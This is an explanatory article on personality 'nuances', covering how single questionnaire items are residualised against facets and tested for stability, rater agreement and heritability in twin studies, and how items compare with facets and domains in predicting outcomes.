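# Personality nuances: what single questionnaire items add to broad traits, and whether narrow behaviours in language models can change on their own

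## What a personality nuance is and how it is separated from broader traits

In personality psychology, a nuance is a lasting characteristic of a person that is narrower than the traits personality tests usually report. Possible examples are liking loud music and planning trips in detail. Psychologists normally measure a nuance with a single questionnaire statement, or with a few statements that mean almost the same thing. Standard tests add such statements up into a few broad scores, such as Extraversion. For decades, researchers treated whatever was specific to one statement as measurement noise. Studies since 2014 have tested that assumption and found that part of the supposed noise has the properties psychologists expect of a trait.

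### Items, facets and domains

Each statement in a personality questionnaire is called an *item*. Respondents rate how well it describes them, or someone they know well, usually on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers convert the ratings to numbers, reverse those for statements worded in the opposite direction, and add them up. Several items on closely related topics give a score for a *facet*, such as anxiety or orderliness. Several facets together give a score for a *domain*, which is a very broad trait. Adding the answers makes sense because they are correlated. For example, sociable people also tend to be cheerful and active.

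The Big Five, or Five-Factor Model, has five domains. In *What personality scales measure*, McCrae and Mõttus (2019) describe Neuroticism as a tendency to emotional distress, Extraversion as a preference for frequent and intense contact with people, Openness to Experience as seeking out new experience, Agreeableness as sympathy and unselfishness, and Conscientiousness as control of one's behaviour in pursuit of one's goals. Most of the early work on nuances used the Revised NEO Personality Inventory, a questionnaire by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae. It has six facets per domain and eight items per facet, for a total of 240 items. For example, "When I go on a trip, I make detailed plans" is a Conscientiousness item, and "I act forcefully and energetically" belongs to the activity facet of Extraversion.

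The HEXACO model has six domains: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. Honesty-Humility is its main addition to the Big Five. Agreeing with "I would be tempted to buy stolen property if I were financially tight" lowers a person's Honesty-Humility score. Agreeing with "I feel like crying when I see other people crying" raises their Emotionality score, and agreeing with "People often joke with me about the messiness of my room or desk" lowers their Conscientiousness score. The HEXACO-100 questionnaire has 100 items, four for each of 25 facets. Each domain has four facets, and the remaining facet, Altruism, does not belong to any single domain.

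Psychologists agree much more about the top of this hierarchy than about the middle. *Nuanced HEXACO* (Henry, Baker and colleagues, 2024) lists published schemes with 10, 15, 25, 30, 38 and 70 traits below the domains. If a nuance is anything below the facets, then where nuances begin depends partly on which set of facets one uses.

### Why the leftovers counted as noise

Classical test theory, the traditional framework for building such tests, treats a score as the sum of the trait and random error. On this view, eight anxiety items are eight imperfect measurements of the same trait, so any item could replace any other. Whatever an item does not share with the others counts as error, which averages out as more items are added.

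Test builders deliberately varied the content of their items to cover a trait better, but few were interested in the variety itself. *Personality traits below facets* (Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues, 2017) describes several versions of this attitude. Hans Eysenck thought that traits consist of habitual responses, and psychologists usually distinguish habits from traits. Douglas Jackson regarded items as samples of the situations and responses in which a broader trait appears. *Cross-rater agreement on common and specific variance of personality scales and items* (Mõttus, McCrae and colleagues, 2014) quotes a group of psychometricians who, as late as 2010, granted that any two items may correlate differently with outside criteria but still called it "silly" to examine every item separately. They had a practical point, because anyone who searches hundreds of items for correlates will find many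 flukes.

Findings about two common measures of reliability cast doubt on the classical view. *Internal consistency* is how strongly the items of a scale go together on a single occasion. *Retest reliability* is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, close enough together that hardly anyone has really changed. In 2011 McCrae and three co-workers compared the two measures across the 30 NEO facets. Facets with higher retest reliability also showed more stability over the years, more heritability and more agreement between observers, but facets with higher internal consistency did not. The two measures should also be about equal if items are interchangeable and reflect only a common trait and random error, but retest reliability was almost always higher.

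Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, found a similar pattern when 416 people filled in that questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. The Unconventionality facet had an internal consistency of .54, which would normally be considered poor, yet its retest reliability was .78. Across the 25 facets, agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings had a rank correlation of .69 with retest reliability and −.07 with internal consistency. That contrast is slightly exaggerated because the agreement figures came from a separate student sample. Internal consistency calculated from the student sample correlated .52 with agreement, or .24 after the researchers controlled for retest reliability.

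McCrae (2015), in *A More Nuanced View of Reliability*, proposed an explanation based on distinct expressions of a facet, which he called *nuances*. The NEO facet Angry Hostility, for example, has one item about bitterness and resentment and another about being hot-blooded and quick-tempered. Someone who is resentful but rarely loses their temper will endorse the first item and reject the second, and will do so again two weeks later. The disagreement between the two answers lowers internal consistency, while their stability over time raises retest reliability.

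His paper was still in press when René Mõttus, a psychologist at Edinburgh and Tartu, first tested the idea directly with McCrae and two Estonian colleagues. In their 2014 paper, they reasoned that random errors are specific to whoever fills in the form, so two people who separately describe the same person should not make the same ones. If the two still agree about an item after the broader traits are accounted for, what remains cannot be only error. Mõttus and colleagues found such agreement on the great majority of items, though it was mostly weak.

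### Splitting an item score

Take one person's answer to one item, as a distance from the average answer. It has three parts:

$$x = c + s + e$$

Here $c$ is the part that goes with facets and domains, $s$ is the part specific to the item that would come back if the person answered again, and $e$ is random error: a misreading, or an arbitrary choice between "agree" and "neutral". If the parts are uncorrelated across people, their variances add up:

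$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

The three parts can't be observed directly, so researchers use a regression to remove $c$ and then a retest to estimate how much of the rest is $s$ and how much is $e$.

Researchers call the regression step *residualising*. The example below applies the procedure to the HEXACO item "If I had the opportunity, I would like to attend a classical music concert", from the Aesthetic Appreciation facet of Openness.

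1. Compute every respondent's score on all 25 facets. For Aesthetic Appreciation, use only the other three items.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the concert item from those 25 scores.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual answer. The difference is the *item residual*.

The concert item has to be left out of its facet score in step 1. Otherwise it would make up a quarter of that score, and the regression would remove some of the content the researcher wants to keep. The domains need no separate step because a domain score is a combination of facet scores. Someone with a residual of +1 likes the idea of a classical concert one scale point more than her 25 facet scores predict.

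Henry and colleagues residualised the HEXACO-100 items in this way, and their medians allow a rough split of a typical item's variance. The median standard deviation was .82 for raw scores and .63 for residuals. Squaring these to get variances gives a residual share of .63²/.82², or about 59%. The median retest reliability of the residuals was .43. Under this model, a retest correlation equals the repeatable share of variance without squaring, so about 43% of the residual variance is repeatable.

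| Part of a typical item's variance | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, before the retest splits it | .397 / .672 | 59% |
| Shared with broader traits | 100% − 59% | 41% |
| Specific and repeatable | .43 × 59% | 25% |
| Random error | .57 × 59% | 34% |

By these figures, a quarter of all the differences between people on a typical item are specific to that item and reappear two weeks later. That is more than half as large as the portion the item shares with all 25 facets together. Under the classical view, this quarter would count as error, along with the rest of the 59%.

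Everything except random error should repeat, so the retest reliability of raw items should be about .41 + .25 = .66, which matches the observed median.

The match is closer than the method justifies. Medians do not combine exactly, since the item with the median standard deviation need not be the item with the median retest correlation. The standard deviations come from seven samples in six countries, while the retest figures come from the 416 people in the 2022 study, where Henry and colleagues gave the raw median as .65. The check also treats the shared 41% as free of error, but facet scores themselves have a median retest reliability of only .81. If the shared part repeated only that well, the total would be about .59. The split is therefore accurate enough to show that the specific part is substantial, but too approximate to support conclusions about differences of a few percentage points.

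The repeatable specific part also varies widely between items. Retest reliabilities of the residuals ranged from .15 to .71. If residuals made up 59% of every item's variance, the repeatable specific part would range from about 9% to about 42% of an item's variance. The upper figure is about as much variance as a typical item shares with the broad traits.

A more serious concern is that residuals can still hold a good deal of broad-trait variance, as Jüri Allik, one of Mõttus's co-workers on the 2014 paper, and others have since argued. A scale of four to eight items covers a broad trait incompletely, so subtracting the scale score leaves some of the trait behind. Henry and colleagues answer that they removed 25 facet scores at once, which takes out much more than a single scale would. This is a fair but partial answer, because the item's own facet, whose variance is the most likely to remain,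 has only three items left by then.

The earlier *Personality characteristics below facets* (Mõttus, Sinick and colleagues, 2019) used a residual retest reliability of .50, from a questionnaire that had domain scores but no facet scores to remove. Henry's group removed facets as well and got .43. The questionnaires differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that incomplete removal of broader traits inflates the specific part somewhat without accounting for most of it.

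### A nuance is not an item

A nuance is a characteristic of a person, and a questionnaire item is one way to measure it. Mõttus and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two. They say that items are the basic units of *measurement* under any theory of personality, and they claim that the specific characteristics behind the items may be basic units of personality too.

Questionnaire items and nuances do not always correspond one to one. An item about always trying again to improve oneself and an item about quickly giving up on self-improvement may measure opposite ends of the same nuance. A single item may also measure two nuances at once. A Czech translation of an item is a different sentence, but it is meant to measure the same characteristic. A badly worded item can fail to measure a nuance that people have.

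An item's residual depends on which facets the researcher removed from its score, and for a typical HEXACO item more than half of the residual is random error. The residual also leaves out part of the nuance. A fondness for classical concerts presumably comes partly from general openness, and that part still belongs to the fondness. Researchers remove it to find out whether anything distinct from the broad trait remains.

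Mõttus and colleagues describe two kinds of nuance. Some specify the situation that triggers a response, as fear of heights does within anxiety. Others specify the response, such as a nervous tic that appears in many kinds of anxious moments. A thought experiment in the 2019 paper involves two people with identical scores on all 30 NEO facets, including Excitement-Seeking. One likes loud music and the other prefers roller coasters. If facets were the lowest level of the trait hierarchy, this difference would be a temporary preference or a mistake in filling out the questionnaire. If nuances exist, the difference should last for years and be noticeable to the two people's friends.

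### What a trait has to show

The thought experiment includes two of the three tests that researchers use in this literature. The tests come from Five-Factor Theory, in which McCrae and Costa define traits as enduring dispositions that have a biological basis and exist outside the rater's imagination. A trait should therefore be stable, visible to different observers and partly heritable. Raw items could pass all three tests merely because they measure broad traits that are already known to pass, so the tests are evidence for nuances only when researchers run them on residuals. Henry and colleagues tested the residuals of HEXACO items, and most passed each test at a modest level.

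*Rank-order stability* is the correlation between the same people's scores at two times, usually years apart. Retest reliability is the same correlation over a short interval, such as two weeks, when real change is unlikely and a low correlation indicates measurement error. Over ten years, a low correlation may mean that people changed, so researchers divide long-term stability by short-term reliability before interpreting it.

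*Cross-rater agreement* is the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and ratings of them by someone who knows them well. Stability alone cannot show that an item captures a nuance, because mistakes can be stable too. A respondent who misunderstands a word in an item will probably misunderstand it again in two weeks. The equation above counts that misunderstanding as part of $s$, where it can't be distinguished from a nuance. The 25% in the worked split is therefore an upper estimate of real specific content, because it includes some lasting quirks in how people describe themselves.

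Biases peculiar to the rater are large for broad traits. McCrae and Mõttus cite a six-year study of Neuroticism, Extraversion and Openness in which retest correlations were about .80, but self-ratings and spouses' ratings correlated at only about .55. They take the difference, roughly 25% of the variance, as stable bias specific to each rater. Two outside observers agree with each other no better than either agrees with the person, which counts against the alternative explanation that spouses see an outer personality while self-ratings reflect an inner one.

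Two raters may agree because they share a false impression. Agreement also does not show that a characteristic lasts. The 2017 paper gives the example of an active woman who has recently been injured. She and her husband will both lower their ratings of how energetically she acts, then raise them again when she recovers. Testing both agreement and stability is therefore useful, because each can reveal problems that the other misses.

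*Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. It does not describe how much of any one person's trait comes from genes. Researchers usually estimate it from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so a greater resemblance between identical twins on an item suggests genetic influence. A simple estimate doubles the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If these were .30 and .15, estimated heritability would be .30. Random measurement error lowers both correlations, so noisy measures such as single items give low estimates even for strongly heritable characteristics.

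This third test is the most open to dispute, because it depends on what one means by a trait. Lewis Goldberg, a leading figure in Big Five research, used trait words as descriptions that need not be stable or reflect any underlying cause. In Five-Factor Theory, a nuance that people acquired entirely by learning would count as a "characteristic adaptation" and not as a trait. Someone who doesn't accept that theory could drop the heritability requirement and still have a real, lasting, visible difference between people. Heritability would still be useful evidence that a residual holds more than noise, since random errors should not run in families.

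Mõttus and colleagues count predictive value in favour of nuances but do not require it, since a characteristic can be stable, visible and heritable without affecting any outcome researchers have measured. An early hint that nuances can be useful for prediction came from the link between the Impulsiveness facet of Neuroticism and being overweight, which rested entirely on two items about overeating. Someone who looked only at the facet score would have concluded that impulsive people in general tend to be heavier.

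## Twin, retest and second-rater studies of single items

The two overeating items could have been a rare exception, so Mõttus and colleagues examined all 240 items of the NEO-PI-3, a slightly reworded version of the Revised NEO Personality Inventory, in their 2014 study. The participants were 2,658 Estonian adults in a national health and gene database. Each filled in the questionnaire and chose someone who knew them well to fill it in about them. About half of these informants were spouses or partners, and most of the rest were friends or family.

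Self-ratings and informant ratings of the raw items correlated at .31 on average. Removing each item's own facet by regression lowered the average to .19, but all 240 correlations were still significantly above zero.

The researchers also used *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities that a statistical model estimates from what several answers have in common. A facet score is a sum of answers, so it includes their random errors, whereas a latent facet contains only what the answers share. With latent domains and facets instead of sums, residual agreement averaged .15 and was significant for 87.5% of the items. The models fitted the data poorly by one of two standard measures until the researchers dropped some weak links between items and traits and added other links. Those changes do not explain the result, because the unchanged models gave an average of .17.

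A correlation of .15 is weak, but agreement varied widely between items. Fourteen items had residual agreement above .30, including those about loud music, scary films, ballet, unusual food, paying debts promptly and planning trips carefully, all of which a spouse would easily notice. Agreement was not significant for 30 items, and it was −.14 for one about controlling emotions.

### How twins separate genes from family

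In a 2017 study, Mõttus and colleagues also tested stability and heritability, using data from 1,599 German twins who had completed the 240-item NEO questionnaire. The sample included 432 complete pairs of identical twins and 258 of fraternal twins, and 93% of participants also had informant ratings. Four hundred of the twins completed the questionnaire again about five years later.

Twin researchers divide the differences between people into three shares. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share associated with genetic differences. The second share, $c^2$, is associated with anything else that makes twins from the same home alike, such as their parents' habits or their neighbourhood. The remainder, $e^2$, includes experiences that differ between the twins, as well as measurement error.

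Both kinds of twins share a home, but fraternal twins share only half as much of the genetic variation. If $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins and $r_{DZ}$ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

$$r_{MZ} = h^2 + c^2 \qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves half of $h^2$, which is why the difference has to be doubled:

$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}) \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}$$

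Suppose the residuals of an item about roller coasters correlate at .20 in identical twins and at .12 in fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (.20 − .12) = .16. The family share is 2 × .12 − .20 = .04, and the remaining .80 is individual experience and error. If the correlation were .20 in both kinds of twins, heritability would be zero and the family share would be .20.

The method assumes that growing up together makes identical and fraternal twins alike to the same degree. If parents take identical twins to the same funfairs but let fraternal twins choose different outings, the formula wrongly attributes some of the effect of upbringing to genes.

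### Results for the NEO items

Mõttus and colleagues residualised every item of the German questionnaire for all 30 facets. Testing 240 items at the usual 5% level would produce about 12 false positives, so they required a p-value below .0002, which is .05 divided by 240. Median agreement between self-ratings and informant ratings was .12, and 60% of the items passed the threshold. Median stability over five years was .34, and 97% passed. The researchers had expected stability of at most about .33, based on McCrae's earlier estimates of how much random error an item contains. The observed figure was close to this maximum, which suggests that nuances barely changed in five years.

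The median heritability of the residuals was .14 in self-ratings, and 116 items (48%) passed the threshold. As a check, the researchers shuffled the residuals among the participants, so that any resemblance between twins would be due to chance. When they reran the analysis, three items passed.

These findings came from one country, and most of the participants were women. In 2019, Mõttus and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same questionnaire and 6,287 new people in six countries. Informants also rated the 709 Czech participants, and the median agreement was .13. The 1,336 Americans had answered twice, on average almost 15 years apart, and the median stability was .23. About 4,200 Australians, Canadians, Danes and Japanese were twins, and the median heritability was .14. When combined with the German data, the medians were .12 for agreement, .24 for stability over an average of about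 12 years, and .14 for heritability.

The four twin samples had median heritabilities between .09 and .11 when analysed separately, yet the pooled sample had a median of .14. A likely reason is that the statistical model cannot give family environment a negative share. When chance makes fraternal twins look too similar in a small sample, the model moves part of the genetic share to family environment, but it cannot make the opposite correction when chance makes them look too different. Small samples therefore tend to underestimate heritability, and the pooled .14 is the better estimate.

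### The same tests with HEXACO

All of this work used versions of one questionnaire, so the results might have depended on how Costa and McCrae wrote their items. Henry and colleagues repeated the three tests with HEXACO items in 10,958 people from six countries. They tested agreement in 5,978 people with informants in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, and heritability in roughly 4,000 twin pairs in Croatia, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom. They tested stability in only one sample, 882 Germans who answered a 60-item version twice, two years apart.

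| Residuals of single items | Agreement | Stability | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, Estonia (2014) | .15 (mean) | not tested | not tested |
| NEO, Germany (2017) | .12 | .34 over 5 years | .14 |
| NEO, seven countries, Germany included (2019) | .12 | .24 over about 12 years | .14 |
| HEXACO, six countries (2024) | .10 | .39 over 2 years | .16 |

Stability falls as the time between the two measurements grows, as it does for broad traits. Residuals did not lose stability faster than whole items. Removing the facets lowered median stability by 36% in the German self-ratings after five years and by 37% in the American data after almost fifteen years.

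Henry and colleagues judged significance by the *false discovery rate*, a more lenient method that limits the expected proportion of false positives among the items that pass. By this standard, all 60 residuals with two-year data were stable, 98% of the 100 residuals showed agreement between raters and 69% were heritable. For the NEO items in the 2019 analysis, the same three figures were 100%, 97% and 74%, or 100%, 82% and 68% by the strict threshold. These percentages depend heavily on sample size. In the 709 Czechs alone, only 43% of the residuals passed the strict threshold for agreement, although the median correlation was slightly higher than in Germany.

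Of the three properties, heritability has the most exceptions. In the 2019 analysis, 51 of the 240 residuals had an estimated heritability of zero, though many of the 51 were stable and visible to others. Twin estimates are based on differences between correlations and so have more sampling error, so some of the items that failed may still be heritable. By the lenient standard, 173 of the 240 residuals (72%) passed on all three properties.

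The shared family environment had almost no effect, with a median of 0 for the NEO residuals and .02 for the HEXACO residuals. Only three HEXACO items showed a significant effect. A small group of NEO items may be exceptions, since 17 of the 51 with zero heritability showed a significant family effect. The evidence for these exceptions is weak, however, because the items' rankings on family influence barely correlated between countries (median .02).

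A person may be born with a disposition to learn to enjoy roller coasters, given the chance to ride one, so a heritable residual doesn't imply a gene for liking them. In the 2017 study, Mõttus and colleagues compare the residual with vocabulary. Vocabulary scores reflect heritable differences in intelligence, even though nobody inherits the knowledge of particular words.

### Why the same items keep doing well

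Medians are little help in judging a particular item. The 2019 study estimated rater agreement, stability and heritability in different people, and the three still correlated at .42 to .46 across the 240 residuals. Items on which Czech couples agreed also tended to be stable in Americans and heritable in the pooled twins. If the residuals were mostly noise, these correlations should have been near zero.

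Greater variation in answers makes correlations easier to detect, and items with more varied answers did better on all three properties. But variation doesn't fully explain why the properties correlate with each other, because they still correlated at .32 or more after the researchers controlled for it.

The NEO items with the highest combined agreement and stability are concrete. They are about new foods, distressing films, holidays among crowds, roller coasters and sports events. The items with the lowest include those about needing a lot of help, believing that most people can be trusted and trying to be respectful. Henry and colleagues found much the same in HEXACO, where the classical concert item had the best overall record and "I wouldn't want people to treat me as though I were superior to them" had the worst. They argue that a good item names an object, activity or situation that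 people react to very differently, while a poor one describes something that almost everyone would say about themselves.

### Correcting for unreliable items

Agreement of .10 or heritability of .16 is well below the figures for broad traits, which often lie between .30 and .60. Part of the gap arises because a residual keeps all the random measurement error of a single answer.

Random error lowers a correlation in a predictable way. If two measurements each have a retest reliability of $r_{tt}$, the correlation a researcher observes is the true correlation multiplied by $r_{tt}$. Dividing by the reliability reverses this:

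$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{r_{tt}}$$

A residual with an observed stability of .30 and a reliability of .40 would have a corrected stability of .30/.40 = .75. Dividing by reliability also corrects heritability, because random error enlarges $e^2$ and shrinks the other two shares in proportion.

Henry and colleagues divided by the two-week retest reliabilities of the residuals, whose median was .43.

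| HEXACO residuals | Observed median | Observed median ÷ .43 | Published corrected median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | .10 | .23 | .25 |
| Stability over two years | .39 | .91 | .94 |
| Heritability | .16 | .37 | .39 |

The last two columns differ slightly because Henry and colleagues divided each item's estimate by that item's own reliability and took the median afterwards. The order matters. Imagine three items with agreement of .06, .10 and .20 and reliabilities of .20, .50 and .40. Dividing the median agreement by the median reliability gives .10/.40 = .25. Dividing item by item gives .30, .20 and .50, and the median of those is .30. For stability there is a further reason, since the observed figure covers the 60 items of the short version and the .43 covers all 100. (The corrected heritability is .39 in the paper's abstract and .40 in its results, presumably through rounding.)

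The 2019 study used the simpler method of dividing medians. It divided by a reliability of .50, borrowed from another questionnaire, which gave corrected medians of .24 for agreement, .48 for stability over 12 years and .28 for heritability. These values depend a good deal on the divisor. In the borrowed data, reliability was .57 when people answered again the next day, perhaps because they remembered their answers, and .46 after about a month. With Henry's .43 as the divisor, NEO heritability would be .33 instead of .28, about halving the gap with HEXACO.

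After correction, the lasting part of a nuance is about as heritable as a broad trait and changes very little over two years. Agreement between raters remains low by comparison. Raw HEXACO items have a corrected agreement of .46, almost twice that of their residuals.

### Stable habits of answering

Dividing by retest reliability cannot remove lasting habits in how a person answers. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, and some avoid the most extreme answer options. A long scale can offset the tendency to agree by mixing statements worded in opposite directions, but a single item has only one wording, so the tendency directly affects its score.

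Henry and colleagues addressed this problem with a stricter correction that relies on two raters. They took 449 of the German participants and correlated an informant's rating from the first occasion with the participant's self-rating two years later. A habit peculiar to either rater cannot raise that correlation, because the other rater does not have the same habit. The correlation is low all the same, since two people never agree perfectly even on the same day. The researchers therefore divided it by the agreement between the same two raters on the first occasion:

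$$\text{stability} = \frac{r(\text{informant at time 1, self at time 2})}{r(\text{informant at time 1, self at time 1})}$$

The median numerator was .15 and the median denominator was .17. The median ratio across items was .83. Estimates for single items are very noisy, and 18 of the 60 exceeded 1, the maximum possible for a true correlation. Mõttus and colleagues had used the same method on the German twins in 2017 and found a median of .77 over five years.

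These figures are good evidence that yes-saying and similar habits do not account for all of the stability. But they describe only the small part of a residual that two people can both see. Residuals make up about 59% of a typical HEXACO item's variance, and raters agree on them at .10, so the specific content that both raters recognise is roughly 6% of the item's variance. The repeatable specific part was about 25% of the variance, so up to three quarters of what looks like a nuance in self-ratings is something only the respondent reports.

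Some of the shortfall may be due to private knowledge, since people know things about their own fears and pleasures that their friends do not. If that were the main reason, raters should agree much better on characteristics that are easy to observe. In the 2014 study, nine judges rated how easily an outsider could assess each item. These ratings correlated at .27 with agreement on the raw items, but only at .15 with agreement on the regression residuals and .12 with agreement on the latent-variable residuals. Private knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and lasting quirks in how people read and answer an item probably explain a fair part of the rest.

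The same worry applies to heritability, because answering habits can also run in families. In the German twins, yes-saying had a heritability of .39 and a family share of .14. Controlling for it lowered the median heritability of the residuals only from .14 to .13. Other shared habits, such as wanting to look good, could still contribute to that heritability.

Informant ratings offer a cleaner test because most twins had asked acquaintances to rate them, preferably ones who did not know the other twin. In those ratings, the median heritability of the residuals was only .04, and 20% of the items passed the strict threshold. The heritability of raw items fell much less, from .26 in self-ratings to .19. Much of the heritability in self-ratings may come from the way people answer questions. Alternatively, informants may be poor judges of such narrow details, and their errors may hide the resemblance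 between twins.

Mõttus and colleagues tried to get around both problems by comparing one twin's self-rating with the informant's rating of the other twin, then dividing by the agreement between raters of the same twin. This gave a median heritability of .52, which would make nuances about as heritable as broad traits. The estimate is unreliable because the calculation doubles a difference between twin correlations and divides it by an agreement of about .12, which multiplies any chance error in those correlations by about 17. The heritability estimates were 0 for a quarter of the items and 1 for another quarter. Firmer evidence comes from the 24 items, a tenth of the questionnaire, whose residuals were significantly heritable in self-ratings and informant ratings separately.

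### Facet variance left in the residual

Allik and others, who argue that residuals still contain broad-trait variance, have a point that one can put into numbers. Suppose that every item in a four-item HEXACO facet correlates at .6 with the true facet, a figure psychologists call its *loading*. The facet then accounts for .6² = 36% of each item's variance. When researchers residualise one item, they have only the other three with which to measure the facet. A standard formula gives the reliability of a sum of $k$ such items:

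$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k \times .36}{1 + (k-1) \times .36}$$

For three items this is 1.08/1.72, or .63, so the regression can remove only 63% of the item's facet variance. Facet variance makes up 36% of the item's total variance, and the 37% of it that remains is about 13% of the total. The regression leaves 77% of the item's variance unpredicted, so about 17% of this residual is still facet variance. Loadings of .5 or .7 leave nearly the same amount, 12 to 13% of the item's variance.

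Removing the other 24 facets as well reduces the problem, because a person's scores on them give some information about the facet that three items measure badly. If they raised the predictable part of the facet from 63% to 75%, the facet variance left in the item would drop to 9% of the item's variance and 12% of the residual. The gain is smaller for a facet that has little in common with the rest. However, facet scores contain the specific content of their own items, so removing all 25 at once can take away some genuine nuance along with the broad traits.

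Facet variance left in the residuals could be mistaken for a nuance, but it would explain only a small part of their retest reliability. If items measured nothing except their facet and random error, their residuals would still repeat to some extent, but by less than 17%. Some facet variance is left over because three items misjudge a person's facet level, and part of that misjudgement comes from random errors that will be different at retest. The part that repeats is 36% × .37², or 5% of the item's variance, which is about 6% of the residual. The residuals would therefore have a retest reliability of about .06, compared with the observed median of .43.

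The calculation depends on how many items remain in the facet, and this varies between questionnaires.

| Items left to measure the facet | Questionnaire | Leftover facet, share of residual | Retest reliability if there were no nuances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HEXACO-60 | 26% | .17 |
| 2 | HEXACO-60 | 21% | .10 |
| 3 | HEXACO-100 | 17% | .06 |
| 7 | NEO | 10% | .02 |

The margin is narrower for agreement between raters. If two raters agreed at .60 on a person's true facet level, leftover facet variance alone would produce residual agreement of about .04 in the HEXACO-100, a sizeable part of the observed .10. In the NEO, with seven items left, it would produce about .01, compared with an observed median of .12, so it is a much weaker explanation for the NEO results.

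The 2014 latent-variable analysis addresses the problem more directly, because latent facets are free of the random error in short sums. Replacing sums with latent variables lowered average agreement from .19 to .15. This suggests that leftover facet variance had inflated the agreement between simple residuals by about a quarter, and that most of the agreement was specific to the items. The comparison is imperfect because each model covered only one domain, so the residuals could still contain content from the other four.

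This objection applies most to the HEXACO stabilities. They all come from the 60-item version, which has only two or three items per facet, so some of the stability in those residuals must be the stability of the facets themselves. The corrected .94 is also too high because it was divided by a reliability from the 100-item version, where the regression removed more of the facet from the residuals. The .77 from the German NEO data, with seven items left per facet, is a safer estimate of how stable nuances are, although it covers five years rather than two.

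No correction of this kind can remove the influence of a trait that the questionnaire does not measure. Mõttus and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that some NEO residuals might belong to broad traits outside the Five-Factor Model. A single missing domain is unlikely to explain the residuals, because the HEXACO questionnaire adds Honesty-Humility and still leaves residuals with nearly the same properties. A missing facet is harder to rule out. For example, the residuals of the overeating items probably belong together, and with a few more questions about food those items could form their own facet.

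## Prediction studies comparing items, facets and domains

Leftover facet variance makes it harder to isolate a nuance, but it doesn't harm predictions of how people live, because these can use everything an item measures, including broad traits. In four studies, Mõttus and various co-workers examined whether adding answers up into facets and domains loses information that is useful for prediction. The outcomes ranged from income and smoking to forgiveness. A full set of items usually predicted them better than facets did, and facets better than domains, but it is less clear how much of that advantage comes from nuances.

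### The common design

A prediction from personality is a weighted sum. Each predictor gets a weight, and a person's predicted income, for example, is the sum of their scores multiplied by those weights. Regression finds the weights that fit a sample best, but in doing so it also fits the accidents of that sample. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. Since 240 weights can absorb many more accidents than five, items would look better than domains even if they contained nothing extra. The studies guard against this as follows:

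1. Split the participants at random into a fitting group, with two thirds or three quarters of them, and a test group with the rest.
2. In the fitting group, find the weights that best predict the outcome from the domain scores. Do the same separately for the facet scores and for the items.
3. Apply each set of weights, unchanged, to the test group.
4. Correlate the predicted outcomes with the actual ones in the test group and square the correlation. The result is the share of variance explained out of sample.
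5. Repeat with new random splits, 100 to 500 times, and average the results.

For step 2 the researchers used *penalised regression*, which gives up some fit in exchange for smaller weights. Their version, the *elastic net*, minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j^2\Big]$$

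Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s outcome, $x_{ij}$ is that person's score on predictor $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the predictor's weight. The first part is the ordinary squared error, and the second is the penalty. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\alpha$ sets the mix between two kinds of penalty. A penalty on absolute values, the *lasso*, can shrink a weight to exactly zero, but it tends to keep only one of a group of similar items, chosen more or less at random. A penalty on squares, *ridge* regression, keeps every predictor and pulls the weights of similar items towards each other. The elastic net combines the two, so it tends to keep or drop similar items as a group.

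Suppose the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, $\lambda$ is .04 and $\alpha$ is .5. An item with an unpenalised weight of .10 then gets a weight of (.10 − .02)/1.02, or about .08, and an item with an unpenalised weight of .02 gets a weight of zero. To choose $\lambda$, Seeboth and Mõttus (2018), in *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions*, divided the fitting group into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, checked its errors on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the check. They kept the $\lambda$ with the smallest errors. They did not use the test group until step 3.

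### Three comparisons

Seeboth and Mõttus studied 8,719 members of a British cohort, all born in the same week of March 1958. They used participants' answers to 50 Big Five items at about age 50 to predict 40 outcomes, 35 of them measured about five years later. On average, domains explained 4.18% of the variance and items explained 5.45%, which is 30% more. Items predicted better for 37 of the 40 outcomes. The questionnaire had no facet scales, so some of the gain could have come from unscored facets.

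Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022), in *The finer details?*, filled that gap with the Big Five Inventory–2, which has 60 items in 15 facets. Their 6,126 American participants had each completed one of two surveys, so about 3,000 people provided data on each of the 53 outcomes. Items predicted 51 of the outcomes better than both facets and domains did. Items, facets and domains all predicted far more than in Britain, from under 3% of the variance in heart disease and substance abuse to over 45% in existential well-being and forgiveness. Many of the American outcomes were themselves measured with psychological questionnaires, and people's habits of answering such questionnaires may raise all the figures.

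The third comparison used the longest questionnaire, the 240-item NEO-PI-3. In the working paper *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality*, Mõttus, Bates and colleagues (2022) used it to predict ten outcomes among 3,561 Estonians. An informant had also rated most participants on the same items, and the main analysis averaged the two ratings. Domains explained a median of 4.2% of the variance in the outcomes, facets 5.9% and items 9.7%. With self-ratings alone, the medians were 4.1%, 5.6% and 8.05%.

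| Mean variance explained in new people | Items in questionnaire | Outcomes | Domains | Facets | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeboth and Mõttus | 50 | 40 | 4.2% | not scored | 5.5% |
| Stewart and colleagues | 60 | 53 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
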